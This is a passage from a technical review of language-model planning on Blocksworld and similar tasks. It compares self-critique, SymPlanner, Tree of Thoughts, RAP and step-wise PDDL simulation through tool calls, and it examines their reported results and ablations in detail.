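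All these loops check a plan only after it is complete, whereas SymPlanner, discussed in the next section, executes each proposed action in a symbolic environment.

### Self-checking since GPT-4

The 2024 finding that self-criticism barely works soon ceased to hold for stronger models in Blocksworld. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) tested non-reasoning models from October 2024. To judge a plan, the model was prompted to look up each action's preconditions, check them and write out the resulting state. In the best version, the model judged each plan five times and the majority verdict was used. On PlanBench's Blocksworld problems, this raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 49.8% to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with VAL as the judge. On Mystery Blocksworld, its score rose from 22.3% to 37.8%, about the same as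 the 37.3% it reached with VAL.

The instructions made most of the difference. In a test with three to seven blocks, Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the judging prompt one after another:

| Judging prompt | Valid plans after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Full instructions | 79.5% |
| Without the PDDL domain | 74.4% |
| Also without the three-step procedure | 64.0% |
| Also without the request to verify each action | 57.5% |

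The first attempt scored about 56%, so a vague request to check the plan added almost nothing. Self-criticism worked when the model imitated a validator. Stechly and colleagues had also asked GPT-4 to reason step by step while judging, but this did not improve its Blocksworld score. Their prompt did not tell it to write out each state. The models also differed, so the prompt may not fully explain the different results. The new method did not improve the Blocksworld score of Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model.

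On the problems with up to seven blocks, VAL's verdicts still gave 92.7%, 13 percentage points more than self-criticism with full instructions. In most of the remaining judging errors, the model had accepted a faulty plan, and a user would not notice these errors.

Reasoning models have nearly eliminated such errors on small problems. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 whether plans from PlanBench were valid. Even on its low reasoning setting, it was right 99.6% of the time and rejected only 0.35% of the valid plans. GPT-4o was right 80% of the time and rejected 32% of the valid plans. GPT-5 did slightly worse when it translated each plan into a formal model for a separate program to check. The check was inconclusive for 7% of the plans and right for about 96% of the rest, so its strictness did not compensate for mistakes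 in the translation.

This result does not show how GPT-5 would perform in a revision loop, because the plans came from the benchmark rather than from GPT-5. GPT-4 had been much worse at detecting faults in its own plans than in random ones. PlanBench's plans are also short compared with the thousand-action plans that recent models can write. Self-checking, like training in the rules, matters most where VAL has no formal model to use.

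Self-criticism by language-model agents is still unreliable. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (September 2026) studied ten agents carrying out tasks on a computer's command line. The agents checked their work in over 99% of cases, and when a check reported an error, it was right about 93% of the time. But the checks missed many errors, and the agents repaired only about half of those they found. A critic can also damage a good plan. In a case from *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), a model's critic suggested a more efficient version of a correct plan, and the revision left out a necessary data-processing step.

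## SymPlanner: a symbolic environment that executes each proposed action

In a revision loop that checks only complete plans, an impossible third action can waste the nine that follow it, because the model wrote them assuming the third had worked. A program that checks each action as soon as the model proposes it avoids this waste, and can show the model the exact state before it chooses the next action. *SymPlanner* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner of this kind for Blocksworld. It calls the checking program a symbolic environment, another term for a symbolic world model.

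The SymPlanner paper tests the method with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, none of which is a reasoning model. Because o1-preview had already solved 98% of PlanBench's Blocksworld problems unaided in 2024, the results are useful mainly for comparing ways of using the same model.

### How SymPlanner builds a plan

SymPlanner uses beam search, which means that it extends several partial plans side by side and regularly drops the weakest. It keeps up to three, each with the state it leads to. One step of the search works like this:

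1. The language model reads the goal, the state and the actions so far, and proposes next actions in English.
2. A parser, also a language model, turns each proposal into symbols. "Unstack the blue block from on top of the red block" becomes `['unstack', 'blue', 'red']`.
3. The environment tests the action's preconditions. If they hold, it computes the next state. If not, it rejects the action.
4. The model sees which actions the environment rejected and proposes replacements, for up to three rounds. Xiong and colleagues call this iterative correction.
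5. The model compares the surviving candidates in pairs, looking at the states they lead to, and the best three go through to the next step. This is contrastive ranking.

The search stops after 16 actions or 32 rollouts (attempts to carry a plan through to the goal), whichever comes first. Finished plans go into a pool, and the model picks one to return.

The feedback in step 4 is less detailed than VAL's. The correction prompt lists the rejected actions but not the preconditions that failed, so the model has to infer why "pick up the red block" was wrong. In the GPT-4 experiments described earlier, naming the first error in a Blocksworld plan helped much more than saying only that the plan was wrong, so adding the failed preconditions might be an easy improvement.

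The lookahead in step 5 may also be shorter than it seems. The published algorithm has the environment simulate each candidate up to the step limit but doesn't specify what chooses the later actions. In the example prompts, the model sees only the state directly after each candidate.

### One round on the three-block example

In the example from the first section, C is on A, A and B are on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. Suppose the model proposes "pick up A", "pick up B" and "unstack C from A". The environment rejects "pick up A" because A is not clear. The model then tries "pick up C", which the environment also rejects, because C is not on the table. The only possible first actions are picking up B and unstacking C, and the beam has room for both.

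So the environment accepts the opening of the faulty plan, since picking up B is possible and merely unhelpful. The next step is where the beam has to choose. The two partial plans have five possible continuations between them, and only three can stay:

| Actions so far | Goal facts now true | Actions still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack C, put it on the table | 0 | 4 |
| Unstack C, stack it on B | 0 | 6 |
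| Unstack C, stack it back on A | 0 | 6 |
| Pick up B, put it back on the table | 0 | 6 |
| Pick up B, stack it on C | 1 | 8 |

The worst continuation is the only one that achieves part of the goal, so a judge that counted goal facts would rank it first and the other four equally. The environment can't help rank them, because it computes the states but not the last column, which would require planning. A good ranking therefore depends on whether the language model, comparing two states at a time, identifies B on C as premature while C is still on A. Keeping three candidates allows for some ranking errors.

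### Tree of Thoughts

Xiong and colleagues compared SymPlanner with two earlier methods that also search through partial solutions. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 propose several next steps, or "thoughts", and judge how promising each was. A standard search algorithm used these judgements to decide which branches to continue and when to go back.

The method improved GPT-4's results on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4 solved 4% of the games when it wrote out its reasoning in a single pass and 74% when it used a tree that kept five candidates at each step. About 60% of the single-pass attempts had already gone wrong after the first equation, so being able to drop a bad start helped.

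That game suits the method because its state is tiny. After 13 − 9 = 4, the prompt lists the remaining numbers, which are easy to judge. Yao and colleagues did not test Blocksworld, and *Chain-in-Tree* (2025), a later study of tree search, left their method out of its Blocksworld experiments on the grounds that it is unsuited to planning with actions. In the general form of Tree of Thoughts, a state is just the problem and the steps written so far. In Blocksworld, the model would therefore have to reconstruct the arrangement of blocks from the list of actions every time it proposes or judges a step.

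### RAP: the language model predicts the next state

RAP (Reasoning via Planning) gives the search an explicit state. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) used one language model both as the agent that ranks actions and as the world model that predicts their effects. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) treats this dual use as RAP's innovation.

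In Blocksworld, a program first lists every action the rules allow in the current state. The language model then receives the state and one of these actions, and describes how the action changes the state. In an example in the prompt, a brown block is picked up, so the hand that was empty now holds the block, and the block is no longer on the table or clear. A program then edits the state to match the model's description.

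RAP therefore applies exact rules to a state that may be wrong. Suppose the model describes the state after unstacking C from A but omits that the hand is no longer empty. The program will then list "pick up B" as a possible action. RAP may add that action to its plan, in which case VAL will reject the finished plan. In SymPlanner, a program also computes the next state, so this error cannot occur.

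To choose among actions, RAP uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs. Each iteration follows the most promising path through the tree, adds new actions at its end, simulates the plan onwards, and uses the resulting rewards to update the values along the path. At each state *s*, the search follows the action *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *w* √(ln *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*, *a*))

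*Q* is the action's estimated future reward, *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to the state, *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the search has tried the action there, and *w* sets how strongly the search favors less-tried actions. Suppose a state has ten visits, and one action has a value of 0.6 after eight tries while another has 0.4 after two. With *w* = 1, the formula gives 1.14 for the first and 1.47 for the second, so the search tries the second action next despite its lower value.

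The rewards in Blocksworld come from the language model's own probability for an action and from the number of goal facts that are true afterwards. Hao and colleagues also tried other combinations:

| Rewards | Success on Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| Action probability and goal facts | 88% |
| The same, plus the model's own judgement of the step | 91% |
| Action probability only | 46% |
| Goal facts only | 21% |
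| The model's own judgement only | 14% |
| None | 2% |

The last row is striking. Without rewards, RAP still had its list of allowed actions and its predicted states, yet it solved almost nothing.

In the three-block example, goal facts can mislead RAP as they would a careless judge, because RAP earns a reward for putting B on C even when it does so too early. Hao and colleagues describe a similar case in which RAP first made the same mistake as a model writing its plan in one pass, but later iterations explored other branches and found a valid plan.

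The four methods differ mainly in who keeps track of the blocks:

| Method | Source of candidate actions | Source of the next state | Choice between candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass prompting | Language model | No separate state | None |
| Tree of Thoughts | Language model | No separate state | Language model rates or votes |
| RAP | Program lists allowed actions | Language model | Tree search with rewards |
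| SymPlanner | Language model, with retries | Program | Language model compares pairs |

### Results on 120 problems

Xiong and colleagues took 20 random PlanBench problems for each of six lengths, from two actions to 12, where the length is that of the shortest plan. VAL checked the plans. The few-shot prompts contained four solved examples. The table gives the share of valid plans with GPT-4.1:

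| Actions needed | Few-shot | Tree of Thoughts | RAP | SymPlanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 35% | 95% | 75% |
| 4 | 35% | 15% | 40% | 45% |
| 6 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| 8 | 20% | 5% | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 15% | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| 12 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| All | 25.0% | 10.8% | 24.2% | 54.2% |

SymPlanner also had the highest total with the other two models. With GPT-4o it solved 50.0%, compared with 17.5% for both RAP and few-shot prompting. With GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model, it solved 21.6%, compared with 12.5% for RAP and 6.7% for few-shot prompting, which was the smallest gain in percentage points.

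The totals overstate SymPlanner's advantage over RAP. SymPlanner could write plans of up to 16 actions, but Xiong and colleagues limited RAP's search to a depth of six, so RAP solved no problem that needed eight or more actions with any of the three models. With GPT-4.1, SymPlanner solved 36 more problems than RAP, and 29 of those were problems that needed eight or more actions. On the 60 shorter problems, SymPlanner solved 36 and RAP solved 29, a difference that could be due to chance.

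Tree of Thoughts had the same limit of six search steps. It still solved one eight-action problem with GPT-4.1, so some of its steps may have contained more than one action.

Few-shot prompting had no such limit, so it is the better comparison, and SymPlanner solved more than twice as many problems (65 compared with 30). But the few-shot baseline had only one attempt, and Xiong and colleagues did not compare SymPlanner with resampling whole plans until VAL accepts one. The baselines also look low. Without examples, GPT-4.1 solved one problem of 120, while the older GPT-4o solved 21. GPT-4 had solved 35% on PlanBench without an example, so the parser probably couldn't read GPT-4.1's answers. In *LLM Reasoners* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo solved 45% of Blocksworld problems with four examples. That sample may have had a different mix of lengths, but a newer model would not normally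 fall to the 25% that the few-shot baseline solved here.

Tree of Thoughts did worse than few-shot prompting with both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The depth limit explains part of this, but it also did worse on the shorter problems. Search requires the model to make more judgements, and the model can discard a good plan if it judges wrongly. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024) found that tree search and repeated correction clearly outperform the simpler method of writing several complete answers and picking the best only when the judge is right at least 90% of the time. SymPlanner's environment meets that standard for whether an action is possible. The language model still judges whether the action is useful, and Xiong and colleagues don't report how often it was right.

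### Why RAP scored so much higher in 2023

RAP's results here are hard to reconcile with the original ones, which came from much weaker models:

| Actions needed | LLaMA-33B, 20 iterations | Llama-2 70B, 10 iterations | GPT-4.1 in the SymPlanner test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 67% | 95% |
| 4 | 88% | 76% | 40% |
| 6 | 42% | 74% | 10% |
| 8 | not tested | 48% | 0% |
| 10 | not tested | 17% | 0% |
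| 12 | not tested | 9% | 0% |

Llama-2 70B solved 51% of the problems overall, and 65% in an easier version of the test where the prompt's examples needed as many actions as the problem. The table leaves out the easier version because it reveals the length of the plan. LLaMA-33B was tested only on problems that needed up to six actions.

The depth limit accounts for the zeros in the last three rows, but not for the drop at four and six actions. That drop more likely comes from losing RAP's most important reward, the probability the model assigns to an action. Hao and colleagues ran open-weight models on their own machines, so they could read this probability for any action. Companies that provide models over the internet often reveal much less. *Chain-in-Tree* ran RAP with Anthropic's Claude models and had to use a separate evaluator because the internal probabilities were inaccessible. Xiong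 and colleagues mention a cumulative reward for RAP but not how they obtained it from OpenAI's models. In the 2023 experiment, removing the action probability cut RAP's success from 88% to 21%, which would be enough to explain the difference.

The prompts may also have contributed. In the tests with Llama-2 70B, Hao and colleagues shortened the solved examples as the search went deeper, to keep them about as long as the rest of the problem. They report that this improved RAP considerably, especially on harder problems.

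It is also unclear how much of RAP's original design Xiong and colleagues kept in their test, because they gave it symbolic feedback from an external model. If that feedback included the states, RAP no longer had to predict them, and the comparison would show little about how much wrong predictions hurt its performance.

*LLM Reasoners* compares RAP and Tree of Thoughts more cleanly. Both used Llama-2 70B and could explore at most ten chains of actions per problem. RAP solved 51% of the problems, the two versions of Tree of Thoughts solved 9% and 8%, and one-pass prompting solved 5%. The study attributes the gap to RAP's explicit world model. That is probably part of the reason, but RAP also had a reward for reaching goal facts, which Tree of Thoughts lacked. The 2023 experiments show that results depend heavily on the rewards.

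### What the ablations remove

An ablation removes one component of a system to measure how much it contributes. Xiong and colleagues ran three with GPT-4.1:

| Actions needed | Full system | Without symbolic representation | Without correction | Without contrastive ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 70% | 50% | 45% |
| 4 | 45% | 70% | 35% | 45% |
| 6 | 60% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 50% | 40% | 20% | 25% |
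| 10 | 35% | 30% | 0% | 10% |
| 12 | 60% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| All | 54.2% | 46.7% | 20.8% | 27.5% |

Without the symbolic representation, the system solved nine fewer of the 120 problems. Xiong and colleagues call this drop substantial, but it could easily be chance. The gain from the representation also came entirely from problems of one length, 12 actions, where the full system solved ten more. Over the other five lengths combined, the full system solved 53 and the reduced version 54.

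Iterative correction depends on the symbolic environment to identify impossible actions, so removing the environment completely should lower the score at least as much as removing correction alone, which lowered it by 33 points. The ablation of the environment lowered it by only 7.5 points, so the reduced version must have kept some source of corrections. Perhaps the model described the states in English while the environment continued to reject actions, or perhaps the model itself decided which actions were impossible. Xiong and colleagues do not specify which. In the first case, the 7.5 points measure the value of exact state descriptions, not the value of checking actions.

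The ablation that removes correction is therefore better evidence for grounding, even though its label doesn't mention symbols. Without correction, the system still had its environment, beam and ranking, but did no better than few-shot prompting.

"Without contrastive ranking" probably means that the model scored each partial plan separately from 1 to 10, since the appendix contains a prompt for such scores and describes it as part of the ablation study. The 27-point drop would then measure how much better it works to compare two plans than to score each one separately. In the prompt's two examples, a useful first move gets 8, and picking up a block only to put it down again gets 3. Many possible actions in Blocksworld would fall between the two, and when plans tie, the search can't use their scores to choose between them.

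### The arithmetic of retries

A short calculation shows why retrying single actions can have such a large effect. Suppose 80% of a model's proposals are possible in the current state. Without retries, the chance that all 12 actions of a plan are possible is 0.8¹², or about 7%. With three independent tries at every step, the chance of finding a possible action rises to

1 − 0.2³ = 0.992

and the chance of getting through 12 steps becomes 0.992¹², or 91%. The extra cost is small, because most steps succeed at once and the average is about 1.24 proposals per step. Resampling whole plans would need 34 complete attempts to match this.

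The benefit grows with plan length, and the ablation fits this pattern. Removing correction reduced successes from 24 to 17 out of 40 on problems that needed two or four actions, and from 41 to 8 out of 80 on longer ones.

Retries help less when some states are harder than others, as with resampling whole plans. If the model is always right in 60% of states and right half the time in the rest, three tries raise the average only to 95% per step, and a 12-step plan succeeds 54% of the time. If the model never found a possible action in a fifth of the states and was always right in the rest, the success rate would stay at 7% even with retries.

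SymPlanner's results suggest that its proposals were far from independent. Suppose the group size of three in its settings means three proposals for each partial plan. If each proposal independently had an 80% chance of being possible, a step would nearly always have at least one possible candidate, and correction would hardly be needed. Since correction made such a difference, either far fewer than 80% of the proposals were possible or the model tended to repeat the same impossible one. A list of rejected actions helps with repetition more directly than plain resampling does.

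Correction requires more computation. With three partial plans, three proposals for each and three rounds, one step could take up to 27 proposals, each requiring a parser call. Xiong and colleagues don't report how much computation this adds. *Deliberate Reasoning in Language Models as Structure-Aware Planning* (2024), an earlier paper with the same first author, counted tokens for older search methods on school mathematics problems. One of these methods, RAP, used about 18,600 tokens per problem, roughly 120 times as many as a few-shot answer. It was slightly less accurate than a majority vote over 32 ordinary answers, which used 5,200 tokens.

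All of these percentages refer to executable plans, which need not reach the goal.

### Why a quarter of the two-action problems failed

With GPT-4.1, SymPlanner failed five of the 20 problems that can be solved in two actions. The size of the search space cannot explain these failures. With up to five blocks, there are at most 25 possible sequences of two actions, which happens when five blocks are side by side on the table, and a program could try them all instantly. One unhelpful action would not have prevented a solution either, because every action can be undone and SymPlanner had 16 steps.

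RAP solved 19 of the 20 with the same model. In RAP's original design, a program lists every allowed action, so the right one is always among the candidates. SymPlanner can use an action only if the language model proposes it. Even on two-action problems, SymPlanner also depended on choosing well between possible actions. Its score on them fell from 75% to 45% when Xiong and colleagues removed contrastive ranking. According to their description, the language model also decides when the goal has been reached, although a program could check this exactly by comparing two lists of facts.

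The prompts in the appendix contain mistakes that may have caused further failures. One of the parser's four examples translates "pick up the orange block" as `['pickup', 'blue']`. The environment checks only whether the parsed action is possible. If the parser repeated this error, the environment could execute an action the model had not chosen, or reject a correct proposal to pick up the orange block because another block was on top of the blue one.

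In an example for iterative correction, the goal is to have the red block on the orange one, but a blue block is on top of the red one. After two rejected actions, the example's answer is to pick up the yellow block, which is possible but doesn't help reach the goal. The helpful action is to unstack the blue block from the red one. In an example for contrastive ranking, two of the three options are impossible, and the environment should have removed them before any comparison. One of them is to stack the red block on the yellow one with an empty hand, and the description of the next state omits the red block.

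Other slips come from describing states in ordinary language. Under the rules at the top of the main prompt, as in PlanBench's, a block is clear only if nobody has picked it up. But one of the worked examples describes the held block as clear all five times the hand holds one, while the next example never does. A person would barely notice, since "clear" is a natural word for a block with nothing on top of it. Under the PDDL rules, though, a block that was both held and clear could be stacked on itself.

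One example makes the opposite error. It ends with yellow on orange, orange on blue and blue on red, but the description omits that yellow is clear. Under the convention that a missing fact is false, no block in this state is clear, so the arm could not pick up anything.

The environment keeps its own record and isn't affected by these descriptions. But the language model has to infer from them what "clear" means before it can propose an action that the environment will accept.

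## PyPDDLEngine: a planning simulator used through tool calls

In SymPlanner, a program controls the search, including when the language model proposes, corrects and compares actions. A language model can also run the search itself if it can use the symbolic world model through tool calls. Göbel, Lorang and colleagues tested this arrangement in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (2026), using PyPDDLEngine, a simulator that runs problems written in PDDL.

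*Automating the Generation of Prompts for LLM-based Action Choice in PDDL Planning* (2023) had already made the central comparison in their experiment, between models that write a whole plan and models that choose one action at a time and read a description of its effects.

### Seven operations

PyPDDLEngine can load a problem, return the current state, list the applicable actions, execute one action, reset to the initial state, return the history of actions, and validate a complete plan. The model calls these operations through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between language models and outside programs. In the three-block example from the first section, a session might begin like this:

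| Operation | Reply |
|---|---|
| Query the current state | C on A, A on table, B on table, C clear, B clear, hand empty |
| List applicable actions | Two: pick up B, unstack C from A |
| Execute "pick up B" | Success; new state with the arm holding B; goal not reached |
| Execute "stack B on C" | Success; new state with B on C and C on A; goal not reached |
| Execute "pick up A" | Failure |
| Reset | The initial state again |
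| Execute "unstack C from A" | Success; new state with the arm holding C and A clear; goal not reached |

After the failure, the model can either reset or take B off C and continue. An impossible action uses up only one call here. For some agents it makes the whole attempt fail, and *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports success of at most 40% for every model that acted online.

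The released software differs slightly from the paper. Glama's directory entry for *pypddlengine* lists ten tools, including one that checks whether the current state satisfies the goal, but none that validates a complete plan.

### The experiment

The experiment, published in March 2026, used 102 Blocksworld problems from the International Planning Competition. Göbel and colleagues chose Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to limit costs. Each method ran once, with a limit of 180 seconds per problem.

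In the stepwise condition, the model received the PDDL domain, the problem and the tools, and executed one action at a time until the engine confirmed a valid plan. In the whole-plan condition, it wrote a complete plan, and a separate validator checked it. If the plan was invalid, the model started again from the original prompt, with no information about the failure. Fast Downward ran in two settings, one that stops at the first plan it finds and one that uses the remaining time to look for shorter plans.

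| Method | Solved | Timed out | Gave up | Tokens per run | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward, either setting | 87 (85.3%) | 15 | 0 | – | – |
| Whole plans | 65 (63.7%) | 37 | 0 | 28,488 | 44,705 |
| Step by step | 68 (66.7%) | 28 | 6 | 169,864 | 254,796 |

Göbel and colleagues call the stepwise advantage consistent but modest. Judging by their results, it could easily be due to chance. The model solved 50 problems with both methods, another 18 only when it worked step by step, and another 15 only when it wrote whole plans. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 15 would occur nearly three times in four.

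The experiment also doesn't measure what a symbolic model adds, because both conditions had one. The whole-plan condition is the resampling method from the GPT-4 experiments described earlier, with a validator that decides when to stop. Solved problems took a median of two attempts, so at most 32 of the 65 solutions came on the first attempt. Without the validator and retries, Claude Haiku 4.5 would therefore have solved at most 31% of the problems. Checking finished plans and retrying at least doubled its score, and using the step-by-step tools instead raised it by three more problems.

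Stepping used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution as the whole-plan method. It used about 14.4 million more tokens in total, or 4.8 million for each of the three additional problems it solved. This is probably because a model working through tools usually has to process the earlier calls and replies again at each new call, so the total grows much faster than the length of the plan. The whole-plan method needs only one answer per attempt, and it made a median of only 15 attempts even on the problems it failed.

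The time limit also puts stepping at a disadvantage. On one problem that the other three methods failed to solve, the stepwise model found a plan of 186 actions in between 108 and 136 seconds. At that pace, 180 seconds would allow about 250 to 310 actions, with no time for resets. Fast Downward's plans for the problems it solved among those numbered in the nineties averaged 375 actions, even after it had spent time shortening them. A longer limit might therefore favour stepping, although it would also give the whole-plan method more attempts.

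Results for a small model may not carry over to larger ones. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored LAMA on the harder Blocksworld tasks without any tools. In *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents*, Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues (2025) connected OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to a blocks-world simulator through the same protocol, but with different instructions. The model writes a whole plan and submits it to a tool that identifies the first impossible action and explains why it is impossible. It executes the plan only after correcting it. This gives the model the kind of feedback that helped GPT-4 most in Blocksworld, but Göbel and colleagues did not test this combination.

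### Short plans and the recall hypothesis

Göbel and colleagues compared plan lengths on the 49 problems that all four methods solved. The table gives the average number of actions, with the problems in competition order, which roughly follows difficulty:

| Problems | Number compared | Fast Downward, first plan | Fast Downward, after shortening | Whole plans | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
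| 0–9 | 10 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 15.8 |
| 10–19 | 10 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 27.4 | 30.6 |
| 20–29 | 9 | 60.0 | 36.2 | 40.4 | 44.7 |
| 30–39 | 6 | 164.3 | 63.3 | 59.7 | 60.3 |
| 40–49 | 7 | 197.1 | 92.6 | 78.0 | 78.6 |
| 50–59 | 4 | 215.5 | 144.5 | 99.5 | 124.5 |
| 70–79 | 3 | 142.0 | 136.7 | 139.3 | 139.3 |
| All | 49 | 96.6 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 55.0 |

Although the model saw every state, the stepwise plans were longer in six of the seven groups and the same length in the seventh, perhaps because a detour stays in the plan unless the model resets or removes it.

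Claude's plans were also shorter on average than those of a planner that was optimizing for shorter plans. Göbel and colleagues suggest that Claude may be recalling solutions from its training data. They argue that a model that worked out its plans would sometimes produce valid but inefficient ones, whereas Claude seemed either to find a nearly optimal plan or to fail.

A fixed method could produce the same pattern. The recipe from the first section, adjusted to leave correctly placed blocks alone, keeps plans fairly short without searching or recalling a particular solution. The comparison with Fast Downward is also a weak test of optimality because neither setting guarantees the shortest plan. Slaney and Thiébaux's specialised program could probably have found the minimum plan length.

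Bohnet and colleagues attribute a similar all-or-nothing pattern in Gemini 3 Pro to a limit on how long a simulation it can carry out. The pattern persisted when they recast the problems as graph editing, a format they believe was absent from the model's training data. This weakens the inference that short plans are a sign of recall, though Gemini 3 Pro is a much stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5.

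The language model may still be recalling solutions from its training data, because the competition problems are public and Göbel and colleagues did not disguise them. New problems with obfuscated names would be a better test, and the researchers propose a similar comparison between familiar and unfamiliar domains.

### The six early exits

On six problems, the stepwise model classified the problem as unsolvable and stopped before its time ran out. The whole-plan method solved four of them, which Göbel and colleagues cite as proof that the model's assessment of its own progress was wrong. The other two classifications must also have been wrong, because a competition problem with a consistent goal can always be solved by moving all the blocks to the table and then stacking them as the goal requires.

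These exits matter more than the difference between the two methods. If the stepwise model had solved the four problems that it exited and the whole-plan method solved, it would have finished with 72 instead of 68. Two of the four are among problems 80 to 89, where the stepwise method solved two and the whole-plan method solved five.

The whole-plan method could not lose problems this way, because a program kept retrying until the time was up. The same rule would be easy to add to the stepwise method. Telling a model that a solution exists may not be enough. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) told models this about the 8-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three grid. GPT-5-mini still sometimes declined to answer or asked for clarification.

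Stopping is sometimes correct, because the benchmark by Jobs and colleagues includes impossible problems, on which an agent that never gave up would waste all its time. PyPDDLEngine can't determine for the model whether a problem is solvable, because it lists only the actions possible in the current state.

### Whether a progress signal is missing

Göbel and colleagues attribute the small gain from stepping to the engine's limited feedback. Its reply confirms that an action was possible and shows whether the goal has been reached, but not how far away it is. The model has to judge that distance itself, and the early exits show that it can judge badly. Göbel and colleagues contrast this feedback with the compiler errors and failed tests that coding agents use to improve.

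The contrast is less sharp than they make it. An outside program rejects actions just as a compiler reports errors, and neither kind of feedback measures how close the work is to completion. Failed tests are more informative because they show which parts of the task remain. In Blocksworld, the nearest equivalent is a list of goal facts that are still false. The model can work out this list from the state it receives, but the list can mislead, as the SymPlanner example showed.

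The three-block example shows what a better signal would have to do. Only two first actions are possible, and the engine accepts both:

| First action | Engine's reply | Goal facts true | Estimated actions left, ignoring delete effects | Actual actions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | Success, goal not reached | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Pick up B | Success, goal not reached | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The fourth column uses the relaxed rules from the PlanBench section, and here the estimate favours the wrong action. With B in the hand, the relaxed rules let the arm stack B on C and then unstack C from A, as if C were still clear. A classical planner can recover from this error because it keeps other branches open and returns to them, but a model that simply chose the action with the lowest estimate would pick up B.

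Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in a different setting in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. Their model answers questions by following links through a network of facts, and each step has a score. An agent based on Llama 3.1 8B that always took the best-scoring step did much worse as the required paths grew longer. Keeping several partial paths helped only a little, but simulating a few steps ahead before choosing helped considerably. They also proved that choosing by step scores can be arbitrarily bad when the scores do not reflect later consequences. So a progress signal may not help much unless it is accurate or the model also looks ahead.

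The 8-puzzle experiments test the explanation more directly. In one, Schepanowski and Ling gave four models the board and a list of valid moves, and a program applied whichever move the model chose. No model solved any of the 50 puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, while GPT-5-mini made an average of nearly 47 valid moves but came only about six steps closer to the goal, measured by how far the tiles were from their places. This supports the view that knowing which moves are possible is not enough. But unlike PyPDDLEngine, which provides the full history, this test showed the models only the current board and the previous move, so they could not tell when they were returning to an older position.

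In another experiment, models that had failed received up to three more attempts, each starting from the last valid position. One version of the feedback included the length of the shortest remaining solution. GPT-5-Thinking's score rose from 30% to 68% with this feedback when the prompt demonstrated a search method, but fell as the feedback became more detailed when the prompt demonstrated ordinary step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5-mini did best with extra attempts and no feedback. The models received the solution length once per attempt, not after every move, so it only roughly approximates the signal that Göbel and colleagues have in mind.

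Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, found that working one step at a time can even worsen performance. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 on the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models made one move per tool call, received the new state and had access to all their earlier moves. They began to fail with fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution, and often got stuck in loops. However, the puzzle has a well-known solution that a model can reproduce all at once, which favours whole answers, and the study ran each condition only once.

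Göbel and colleagues propose adding distance estimates to PyPDDLEngine's replies, but this experiment does not yet seem to have been published. Its result would be hard to interpret without also testing a program that always takes the action with the best estimate. If the distances were exact, that program would solve every problem by itself, and any success by the language model would show only that it could pick the smallest number from a list.

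## Planning ahead compared with acting step by step when an invalid action is fatal

With PyPDDLEngine, attempting an impossible action uses up one of the model's calls. Outside a simulator, it may do irreversible damage. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (October 2026), by Oriol Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, therefore treats an impossible action as a safety violation that ends the attempt. The study compares agents working under this rule with the same models writing a whole plan in advance.

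The four models are OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, all non-reasoning models from 2024 and early 2025. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose non-reasoning models because the prompting methods they wanted to test were designed for them. The scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform, so the comparison between planning ahead and acting step by step matters more.

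### Fifty tasks in two settings

The benchmark has ten tasks in each of five domains. Three domains are standard: Blocksworld, Logistics, and Gripper, in which a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. The other two are new. LoadBalancing involves distributing traffic across servers, and Hospital involves assigning patients to beds, which staff must clean between patients. Two tasks in each domain have no solution. The shortest plans for the other 40 range from 2 to 63 actions.

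The model never sees the PDDL. It works from descriptions in plain English, while VAL checks every action against the hidden PDDL model.

In the offline setting, the model receives the full description and returns either a complete plan or the word "UNSOLVABLE". In the online setting, it starts with a short instruction and works through tool calls. It can use some calls to look up information, such as the goal, the rules for each action or the current state. It uses another call to carry out an action, and another to declare that the goal is reached or that the task is impossible. A call with a misspelled name only returns an error message, but an action whose preconditions do not hold ends the episode. The instruction includes a warning about this.

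In one LoadBalancing task, two servers each handle one unit of traffic and a third unit is waiting. The goal is to have the first server handle all three units and switch the second server off. The rules allow switching a server off only when it has no traffic, so an agent that starts by switching off the second server fails immediately. GPT-4o solved the task with eight calls. It looked up the task, the rules and the state, carried out four actions, and declared the goal reached.

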